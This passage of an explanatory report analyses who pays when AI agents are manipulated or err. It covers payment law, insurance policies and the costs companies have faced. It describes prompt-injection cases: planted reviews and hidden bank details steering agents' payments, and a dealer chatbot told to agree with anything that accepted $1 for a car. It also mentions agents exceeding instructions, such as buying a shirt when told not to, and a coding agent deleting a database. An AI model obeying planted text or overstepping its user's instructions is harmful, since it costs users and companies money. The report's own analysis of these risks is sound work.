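| A transfer from a consumer's bank account | The consumer | A finding that the transfer was unauthorised, which leaves the bank with at least $9,500 if the consumer reports it in time |
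| A transfer from a company's bank account | The company | Proof that the bank failed to follow a commercially reasonable security procedure |
| A cryptocurrency transfer | The wallet's owner | The thief returning the money, or the currency's issuer freezing it |

### A consumer's credit card

A cardholder whose AI agent was manipulated into making a charge can argue that the charge was unauthorised. Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and requires the card issuer to prove authorisation, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains. But the limit doesn't apply if whoever made the charge had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), this standard is broad enough that it arguably covers an agent that exceeded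 its instructions.

A complaint that the furniture never arrived is more likely to succeed, because cardholders can dispute goods that weren't delivered as agreed, even if they authorised the purchase. After a reasonable investigation, the issuer credits the cardholder, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. If the sham shop has already emptied its account, the bank that handles its card sales bears the loss instead.

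The cardholder has a weaker case if the attacker only steered the agent to the wrong sofa at an honest shop, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin expects some consumers to claim a failed delivery when they simply regret the purchase. Merchants can often win such disputes, but each one costs money to fight, according to Suresh in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article for the payment processor Worldpay. An honest shop can therefore lose money because of an attack on a customer's agent, and too many disputes can also lead to penalties or the loss of its payment processor.

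### A consumer's bank transfer

Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, but state law governs wire transfers. Regulation E is part of the same rules that made American banks refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, so the bank would bear at least $9,950 of the $10,000. A consumer who reports it later, but within 60 days, can lose up to $500. Here too, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

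Whether a transfer counts as "unauthorised" therefore determines who bears nearly all the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, quotes the definition as covering transfers by someone other than the consumer "without actual authority to initiate the transfer". The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", which the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is "fully liable" for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

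Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the question largely settled. Users who hand over their credentials are responsible for what the agent does, unless they had told the bank they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. On this reading, the consumer loses the whole $10,000.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, treats the question as open and asks what happens if an outsider compromises the agent. A consumer could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer and never had permission to use the account. The commentary gives this argument some support, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The argument would be strongest if the attacker had stolen the bank password from the agent and used it directly.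 In the furniture case, the password never left the agent, and the bank could reply that the consumer's chosen agent made the payment.

Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), also a law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly end up paying for agents' mistakes. Regulation E can make banks liable for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But if the agent asked the bank to send $10,000 to a particular account and the bank did so, it's hard to see what the bank got wrong. Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail, although a court might hesitate to treat the victim of a planted instruction like someone who trusted a careless relative.

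The agent's provider might also owe the refund. The CFPB considers a company a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A provider that gave users its own payment credential could meet that definition, but one that only logged in with the customer's bank password probably wouldn't.

### The same transfer in the UK and the EU

Payment providers in the UK and the EU also have to refund payments that a consumer didn't authorise, and some lawyers think this puts banks there at greater risk than banks in the United States face under Goodwin's reading. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* warns that a consumer can plausibly blame the agent for a purchase they never asked for. The bank may then have to refund the purchase if there is no evidence that the consumer authorised it, even when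 the goods arrived.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also generally had to reimburse consumers whom criminals trick into authorising a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. It isn't clear whether this covers cases where the criminal tricks only the consumer's AI agent. The United States has no equivalent, though Alston & Bird (2024) described a proposed bill that would have extended federal protection to transfers "fraudulently induced" by a scammer.

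European rules can also stop an agent from paying. They require strong customer authentication, usually two separate proofs of identity, and Suresh notes that agents can fail this check. In July 2026 Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe that met the requirement by linking each transaction to a verified user and an explicit instruction. More than 30 card issuers but only four merchants took part, according to TinyFish, a company newsletter.

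### A company's bank transfer

Businesses get much less protection than consumers. Their transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. A bank and its business customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment.

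The manufacturer's invoice agent would pass such a procedure because it logs in with credentials the company gave it. If the agent sends $10,000 to a criminal, the company bears the loss and still owes its real supplier. Article 4A makes an exception for a customer who can prove that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who gained access through its systems. The company could hardly prove that, because its own agent sent the order.

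A mismatch between the payee's name and the account number may not help the company either. If the agent names the real supplier but uses the criminal's account number, the receiving bank can generally rely on the number unless it knows that the two don't match.

The company could shift the loss to its bank if the bank skipped an agreed step. For example, if their agreement required the bank to phone a named employee before paying a new account and the bank didn't call, the bank would have trouble making the company pay. If the bank followed the agreed steps, the company can only ask for a recall and hope that the thief hasn't moved the money. In Gordon-Loeb terms, the company then bears the whole of L, which it can reduce by agreeing on stricter checks with its bank.

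### A cryptocurrency transfer

Some payment systems built for agents have no dispute process. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes one called x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Payments settle instantly, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen funds, but most do so only at the request of a court or the police.

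The owner of a robbed wallet therefore depends on the issuer choosing to help or the thief choosing to return the money. The person who took money from Grok's wallet returned most of it. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for the lowest fees will route payments through systems like this. A user could then lose the right to dispute a purchase without choosing to.

### When a company's own system makes the promise

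A company can also owe money because of what its AI system tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay.

The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission," according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The law firm Dentons reports that he awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

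The principle predates chatbots. Sookman (2024), a lawyer's commentary on the case, cites an American court that held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal issued by its computer. Most US states have also adopted a law that lets software agents form a contract even if no person checked what they did. If a planted review makes a company's purchasing agent order $10,000 of chairs from an innocent seller, the company may well have to pay for them.

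In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result and dismissed a user's claim against a chatbot's developer. The chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and offered compensation if it was wrong. The law firm Gowling WLG puts the promised sum at 100,000 yuan, while the news site Sixth Tone reports that the user sued for nearly 10,000. The court ruled that an AI can't make legally binding promises by itself and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to speak for the company. Neither side appealed. The facts also differ from those in Moffatt, where Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its fares.

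Neither user had tried to manipulate the chatbot. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable for him to trust the airline's answer. A hotel guest who poses as a regional manager to get a free suite, as in one of Zhang's scripts, couldn't make that argument. *Moffatt* therefore gives companies a reason to prevent their agents' honest mistakes, but it does little to help a dishonest customer collect on a promise. The company can still lose money, because an agent with a refund tool pays immediately and suing a customer over $50 costs more than it recovers.

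### Contracts that leave the risk with the buyer

A company that loses $10,000 through its agent might try to recover the money from the agent's vendor or the model's developer. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. Under that limit, a company that pays $3,000 a year for its invoice agent could recover at most $3,000, and only after showing that the vendor was at fault. The limit would stay the same even if the company let the agent handle ten times as much money.

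Software that limits spending can come without a guarantee. Visa sells payment controls that let a business restrict what its cards can buy, but it provides them "AS IS" and, as far as the law allows, excludes liability for "any failure of authorization controls to block or allow a card transaction". These terms aren't specific to AI, but a business might well use such controls on an agent's card. If the controls fail and the agent overspends, the business can't count on Visa to cover the excess.

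Consumers have even less bargaining power. Participants in a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims against agent providers, since most online tools have arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. Goodwin says large merchants can use contracts to shift responsibility for disputed purchases to the agent platform, but smaller merchants usually can't.

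A user can still claim that the provider's agent exceeded its authority, but payment law doesn't settle such disputes, so courts would have to decide them case by case. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves an hour between connections to clear customs and recheck bags. That example involves no attack. If someone had planted text to manipulate the agent, the provider could also argue that this person was really at fault.

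### What card networks and banks promised in 2026

By April 2026 Visa's rulebook explicitly covered purchases by agents, while Mastercard's public rules didn't mention them, according to FBT Gibbons. Visa requires companies that provide payment agents to register, verify users' instructions, enforce the limits users set and keep records. TinyFish quotes a clause that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". On its own, that clause would make the victim of a manipulated agent pay, but the cardholder could still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

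In June, Visa announced that ChatGPT would be able to shop and pay with users' linked cards. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, said the company would handle disputes with essentially the same rules as before (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Those rules depend on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it properly. Forestell conceded that this might change if both had done everything right but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem".

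Forestell said Visa was changing its payment tokens and data collection to prevent problems such as manipulated agents, but this doesn't settle who pays when prevention fails. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in either network's public guides. Suresh also finds no clear rule for purchases where the agent misunderstood its user or went beyond its instructions.

Mastercard has also focused on evidence. In March it introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links a consumer's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, said "everyone needs facts, not guesswork" if something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

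American Express went further and promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, Fortune (2026) reported in April. The terms on its *The next generation of commerce* page apply to US credit cards. The agent has to send American Express the cardholder's authenticated instructions, the purchase has to deviate from them, and the cardholder has to try to return the goods first.

Those terms have no exception for purchases caused by an attacker, so they appear to cover an agent buying the wrong model because of a planted instruction. But American Express can reject a claim if the user's instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. A user who asked for the best headphones would therefore struggle to prove that the agent had disobeyed if an attack made it buy a similar pair, and swaps between similar products were the attacks that worked best in StakeBench. The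 page still describes the protection as a future offering, although Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, names American Express as the only card provider offering it.

Banks have been less welcoming to AI agents. CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in October large US banks were finding agents they hadn't vetted inside customers' accounts. Customers who give an agent their bank password often break the bank's terms. Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, told Kiplinger that if a customer authorises an AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility".

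Perhaps few disputes have tested these positions so far. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said consumers weren't yet handing agents control of their payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*.

### Accurate records that don't settle a dispute

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), an article that Fortune republished in August, shows how hard it can be to settle a dispute over a purchase the user didn't authorize. In its example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

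The shop accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user might have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy never left the provider's system. Luitel proposes that each task carry a reference number that appears in every company's records, along with a signed statement of the task's limits for the shop to check before the sale. Google's signed payment mandates do part of this, but they don't determine who bears the loss.

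A Senate bill introduced in July, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records. The US standards agency, NIST, plans to start with agents that work inside organisations and may consider consumers' agents later.

Missing records hurt whoever has to prove authorisation. In a disputed consumer transfer, that is the bank. Suresh compares a merchant's dispute without a signed mandate to a coin flip, and adds that card issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

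Better records would spare banks and merchants some of these losses, but they could leave a manipulated user worse off. If the manipulated purchase stayed within the user's limits, like the $119 running shoes, the bank could use a complete record of the purchase to refuse a refund. The record would help the user only if it also preserved the page the agent read.

### Who has a reason to prevent manipulation

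A company that lets an agent pay from the company's bank account has the most direct reason to spend on agent security. Under Article 4A, the company usually bears the loss, and it may recover little of the money under its contract with the vendor. A company whose agent grants refunds is in a similar position. If losses drive spending on agent security, the effect should be strongest in companies like these.

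Vendors and developers can leave much of the cost with their customers, but they still lose business if buyers notice the losses and go elsewhere. A payment platform can also face network fines or claims from its users. Visa and Mastercard write the rules and can penalise careless providers, but a bank, a merchant or a cardholder normally bears the loss on a disputed purchase. American Express issues many of its own cards, so under its promise it would bear the loss on some manipulated purchases itself, which would give it a reason to be selective about the agents it registers.

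Consumers and small merchants often have a reason to prevent manipulation but little power to do so. A shop can remove planted reviews from its own site, and a consumer can give the agent a separate account with a limited balance, as Kiplinger advises, but neither can make the model better at ignoring an attacker's text.

Banks' incentives depend on how courts read Regulation E. If a transfer by a manipulated agent counts as unauthorised, a bank could lose $9,950 on the furniture payment and would have good reason to block agents it hasn't vetted. If Goodwin is right, the bank loses little more than the time spent handling the customer's complaint.

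## What insurers cover, exclude and charge for

A manufacturer whose AI agent sends $48,000 to a criminal usually can't recover the money from its bank, so it may file an insurance claim. Coverage can depend on whether the criminal deceived a person or only manipulated software.

### Four policies that might pay

Until recently, few policies mentioned AI, and insurers handled AI losses under their general wording. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says such policies still carry most of the risk from agents. The insurer Chubb warns in a guide that one AI incident may trigger several policies.

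| Policy | What it mainly covers | Difficulty when someone manipulates an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The company's own money, lost to theft or fraud | The wording may require a deceived employee |
| Cyber | Data breaches, interrupted systems and the clean-up | The agent may have had permission for everything it did |
| Professional liability | Clients' claims over bad advice, poor work or failed technology | It doesn't replace the company's own stolen money |
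| General liability | Other people's claims for injury, property damage or defamation | It rarely covers purely financial losses, and new exclusions remove AI |

The crime policy is the first one to check for the invoice fraud. Cyber insurance suits a data leak better, but Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out that these policies often depend on terms such as "unauthorized access". An agent with valid credentials may not fit those terms, though a policy may still pay if the result is an ordinary data breach. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database by mistake, would have had a weaker claim than a company whose agent was manipulated by an outside attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses the PocketOS case to show that without an intruder, nothing may trigger the policy.

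### When the criminal deceives only the agent

Basic crime cover often doesn't pay out even when a criminal tricks a person. According to an article in the National Law Review, some courts treat the order to the bank as genuine because an authorised employee gave it. Insurers therefore sell add-ons for social engineering fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The wording of these add-ons varies, so cover for the $48,000 invoice would depend on which one the company had bought.

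The manufacturer's best chance of coverage is the standard form from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts model policies for US insurers. The version in PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) covers losses from "your having, in good faith, transferred" money on a false instruction that appeared to come from a vendor. Because "your" refers to the company, the manufacturer could plausibly argue that it acted in good faith through its software. The insurer could also plausibly reply that only a person can act in good faith, and that the form exists to protect companies whose employees have been fooled.

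A Travelers policy litigated in federal court in Minnesota looks less likely to cover the loss. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* quotes the policy's definition of social engineering fraud as "the intentional misleading of an Employee or Authorized Person by a natural person" who impersonates a vendor or employee. The criminal in the invoice example is a natural person, but misled only an AI agent. Unless "Authorized Person" includes software, this part of the policy wouldn't pay.

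The manufacturer could then try the same policy's computer fraud cover, which had a limit of $1 million instead of $100,000. That cover excludes losses that occur when an employee or authorised person changes data because of a fraudulent instruction. If an agent is neither, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and the company could in theory recover more than if the criminal had fooled an employee.

The court's other reasoning would probably defeat this claim too. A criminal had broken into the email account of a manager at SJ Computers and sent false invoices to the chief executive, who paid them. The court held that the break-in didn't directly cause the loss, because the company lost money only when the chief executive paid. It also applied an exclusion for fraudulent instructions used as source documents for entering data or sending instructions. The hidden bank details fit that exclusion well,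 so the manufacturer might recover nothing under either part of the policy.

Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* also pays only if "an Employee verified the Transfer Instruction" by a call-back or another established procedure, and the company has to keep a record of the check. A company whose agent handles the Friday invoices alone can't meet this condition. It could if an employee phoned the supplier before the agent paid a new account, and that call would also have stopped the fraud.

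In *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, an article for the broker WTW, Wells (2026) reports that crime insurers still suggest AI won't affect an otherwise valid claim. But Wells advises companies to check their wording, since policies commonly define an employee as a "natural person", which an AI agent is not. Newer deepfake cover deals with criminals who use AI to deceive people, so it doesn't solve this problem.

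### Typical limits

Even when a claim is valid, cyber and crime policies often cap cover for payments obtained by deception at $250,000 or less (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026, *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*). That would be enough for the $48,000 invoice but would cover very little of a loss like Orion's $60 million.

The retention, the part of a loss that the company must bear before the insurer pays anything, can matter more than the policy's limit. DeField and colleagues describe a cyber policy with a $100,000 limit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention, under which the insurer would pay nothing for a $48,000 fraud. Crime policies usually have lower retentions, and companies that make large transfers can buy extra crime cover worth millions.

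Claims involving AI can have their own caps. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover, of which only $500,000 is available for an AI claim.

### The exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced optional exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025). The definition of generative AI covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses, so it includes both agents and chatbots.

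These forms hardly matter in the invoice fraud, because general liability insurance wouldn't have replaced the stolen money anyway. They matter more to a company whose public chatbot defames somebody. If its policy includes CG 40 47, the company may have to pay for a resulting lawsuit itself, which gives it a stronger reason to control what the chatbot writes. In this respect, the best-known AI exclusion weakens the claim that agents give companies the greater incentive.

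Other exclusions could affect agents more. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that major insurers were seeking approval to add exclusions to professional liability policies and to cover for directors and officers. Some of these are "absolute", meaning they bar any claim that results from any use of AI. Trout and colleagues name WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among the companies that have filed their own AI exclusion forms, and report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

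*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all have put them into practice. Phillips warns that an insurer could use a broad exclusion to dispute a claim just because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. By contrast, leading cyber insurers have added wording that treats a security failure caused by AI like any other.

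### Insurers that sell cover for AI

Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for AI-specific risks such as hallucinations and underperforming models, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies to account for agents. Separate AI policies currently have limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues call them expensive and often narrow in what they cover.

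The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities and examines the client's risk management before offering cover. It avoids covering medical diagnostics and mental health applications. The broker Founder Shield includes AI malfunctions and hallucinations in professional services policies, which cover losses to clients. For an extra charge, it can extend the cover to mistakes such as an AI ordering too much stock. One commercial property firm tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy.

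Most of these descriptions concern a model's own mistakes. If a hidden instruction leads an agent to pay a thief, the policy's wording determines whether the agent "malfunctioned". A buyer worried about fraud would therefore want the policy to mention payments caused by prompt injection.

### How to price an agent

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, proposes eight kinds of shared infrastructure for insuring agents: incident data, models of correlated losses, technical standards, clear contracts, risk assessment, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they built this infrastructure together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a market, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers.

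The proposal includes a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, which is the average cost of an incident multiplied by its chance per unit of use and by the amount of use. The next two adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, and for the industry. Accumulation is an extra charge for the risk that one fault hits many customers at once.

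Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays 10,000 invoices a year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $48,000 loss. The expected loss is $4,800 a year. With a sector factor of 1, an accumulation factor of 1.25 and a profit margin of 20% of the premium, a well-protected agent with a system factor of 0.8 would cost $6,000 a year to insure. A poorly protected agent with a system factor of 1.2 would cost $9,000, so better protection would save the company $3,000 a year in premiums.

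But these numbers are invented. If the chance of a loss were 1 in 10,000, both premiums would be ten times as high. Insurers lack the data to calculate real figures. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely include exact costs, that many lawsuits end in private settlements, and that agents often fail without anybody noticing. Waiting for more claims may not help much, because agents change so quickly that loss data soon becomes outdated.

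Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use tests in the meantime. Simulated attacks would show how much damage an agent could do, and trials of ordinary work would show how often it fails. Model providers could supply records of how much each customer uses its agents. This approach should work better for accidents than for attacks, because no test can measure how often attacks happen. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price the criminal misuse of AI.

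### How insurance can weaken or strengthen protection

A company that insures a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the Gordon-Loeb example, the company could justify spending about $43,000 to protect its refund agent, but nothing if an insurer covered the whole $4 million loss for a fixed premium.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays, restores some of the incentive to spend on security. With a $1 million deductible, the company would bear a quarter of the loss and would do best to spend about $11,600, still much less than it would spend without insurance.

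A premium that falls when a company improves its protection can give the company more reason to spend on it. In the example, spending $43,000 on protection reduces the expected loss from $200,000 to about $63,000. If the premium fell by the same $137,000, even a fully insured company would want to spend the $43,000. Real discounts are smaller. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% from cyber insurers for excellent security, and premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. A 25% discount on a $200,000 premium would save $50,000, enough to pay for the protection, but the company might buy only the cheapest measures that qualify.

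Insurers can also make controls a condition of paying a claim, as Intact does with its call-back. This can be a stronger incentive than a discount, because a company that skips the call has paid for cover it can't use. In its *Fraudulent Impersonation Application*, AmTrust Financial asks whether a company verifies all transfers, only those above a certain amount, or none. The question appears under "Rating Information", which suggests the answer affects the price.

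The best precedent for insurers rewarding customers who protect themselves comes from medicine. US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists studied past claims to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the insurance programme was only one cause.

The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. A German survey found that insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, though this may be because careful companies were more likely to buy insurance. Scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage attacks by criminals who expect insured victims to be able to pay.

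### AIUC-1 and the missing discount

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has created AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. According to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?*, the standard has 51 requirements in areas such as security and reliability. To be certified, an agent must meet set scores in tests repeated every quarter.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained certification after 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. The programme's test scenarios include prompt injection. ElevenLabs says the certification "enabled" insurance for its agents, and Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy. ElevenLabs helped develop the standard's requirements for voice agents, so it has an interest in promoting the standard.

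This is some evidence that passing an audit can help a company get insurance, but there seems to be no public record of AIUC-1 lowering a premium or raising a coverage limit. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward companies for meeting robust standards, but the discounts they cite come from other kinds of insurance.

### Why insurers exclude AI

An insurer may exclude a risk without expecting large losses from it. Lyons says insurers are cautious because AI can repeat one error thousands of times and because they have little loss history to work from. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Phillips is more critical and sees absolute exclusions as a sign that insurers can't adapt their underwriting and risk models to new risks.

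Insurers may also exclude AI from general policies in order to sell the cover separately. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", as companies buy back the cover they have lost.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk despite a lack of data. Early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, and a later study found this roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated 1 in 20,000. But reactors changed much more slowly than AI agents do.

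Premiums would be better evidence than exclusions of the losses insurers expect. If an insurer charged much more to cover an agent that can make payments than a chatbot that can only produce text, that would show it expected the agent to cost it more. No such price comparison seems to be public.

Exclusions should encourage companies to protect their agents, because they leave companies with more of the loss. But this works only if companies notice the exclusions, since a company that wrongly believes its insurer will pay has no new reason to spend on security. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply evidence to underwriters, argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies don't know they have lost cover.

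## What public chatbots have cost the companies behind them

A public chatbot can embarrass a company, lower its market value, get it sued or attract a regulator. Embarrassment and a fall in market value are mostly reputational harm, since they depend on what customers and investors think of the company. But a company owes a court judgment or a fine even if its customers don't care. The claim that agents give companies a stronger reason to invest in security depends on the assumption that chatbots mostly cause reputational harm. Several famous cases fit that assumption, but the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose main product was its chatbots, fits it badly.

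### A $76,000 car for $1

In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, then offered $1 for a new Chevy Tahoe, a car that sold for over $76,000. The chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, accepted and called this "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*. The dealer didn't honour the deal. People flocked to the site until the dealer shut the chatbot down, according to a report in the same database.

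The dealer's only known loss was its chatbot. The direct prompt injection worked, but the chatbot had no tool for selling cars. If it had been able to complete a sale, the same message could have cost the dealer most of the car's price. Unlike Air Canada's passenger, this customer couldn't plausibly claim that the chatbot had misled him.

But embarrassment did make the supplier, Fullpath, act quickly. Market Realist reports that its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, had already received an alert about unusual traffic when an employee told him about the posts. His team switched off the bot for that dealer. About a day after the flaw became public, The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbot and found it largely locked down. By contrast, Meta's support assistant, which could reset passwords, stayed exposed for about six weeks.

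### Alphabet's two bad days

The largest sums attributed to chatbot mistakes are falls in Alphabet's share price. In February 2023, its subsidiary Google advertised a new chatbot, Bard, with a video in which Bard misidentified the telescope that took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% on 8 February and closed 7.68% lower, according to Zee Business' *How Bard's goof up cost Google over $100 billion in market value* (2023). In *A robot's $100 billion error*, Bove (2023) attributed the day's fall to Bard's mistake.

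Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, also attributed that day's fall in Google's shares to a company event that "failed to dazzle" and to fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. An investor who thought Google was behind in AI would have sold even if Bard had made no error about the telescope. The shares fell about another 4% the next day, but in early April they closed above their pre-error price.

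A year later, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and other historically inaccurate images. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. On Monday 26 February, Alphabet's shares fell about 4.4%, reducing its market value by roughly $80 billion. By 18 March the shares had more than recovered, helped by reports that Apple might put Gemini on the iPhone. Google began restoring the feature only in late August.

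These were paper losses, like Meta's fall after the Instagram takeovers, and shareholders who waited a few weeks got their money back. But a recovery doesn't prove that the mistake cost nothing, because the shares might have risen higher without it.

### What share prices can measure

Economists have a better method for estimating such effects, called an event study. They use a share's past behaviour to predict its return on the day of the news, given what the whole market did, and subtract the prediction from the actual return:

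abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. On the day of the Bard fall, the S&P 500 fell by about 1.1%. If α is zero and β is 1, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −6.6%, and roughly $14 billion of the $100 billion loss came from the wider market's fall.

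That still leaves everything else investors learned about Alphabet that day. A large company's share price often moves by 2% in a day without any obvious reason, so a single case can reveal only a large effect. Studies of many companies can detect much smaller effects, because unrelated movements tend to cancel out. With 79 unrelated events and typical movements of 2%, the noise in the average shrinks to about 0.2%.

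There seem to be too few chatbot scandals at listed companies for a good study of this kind, but economists have studied data breaches for more than 20 years. Gordon and Loeb, who devised the model of security spending, wrote an early study with Campbell and Zhou, *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (2003). Acquisti, Friedman and Telang followed with *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006). The more recent studies in the table are *Much Ado about Nothing* (2019) by Richardson, Smith and Watson, and *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021) by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues.

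| Study | Sample | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 43 breaches, 1995–2000 | About −5% if confidential data was exposed, no clear effect otherwise |
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79 privacy breaches | About −0.6% on the day of the announcement, no longer significant within days |
| Richardson and colleagues | More than 800 breaches | Smaller than −0.3% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Successful cyberattacks, 2005–2017 | About −1% over three days if customers' financial data was stolen, no clear effect otherwise |

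The typical effect is small, and Richardson and colleagues found that, apart from a few catastrophes, breached companies later performed about as well as similar companies. But even 0.3% of a $10 billion company's value is $30 million, or more than 600 fraudulent invoices of $48,000.

Not all of that should be counted as reputational harm, because investors also expect a breached company to pay for lawyers, fines and repairs. The share price reflects both these costs and any expected loss of customers. Kamiya and colleagues tried to separate the two. They found that shareholders lost much more than the attacks' direct costs when thieves took financial data, and that sales growth slowed at large companies and retailers. This is decent evidence that some customers leave after an attack.

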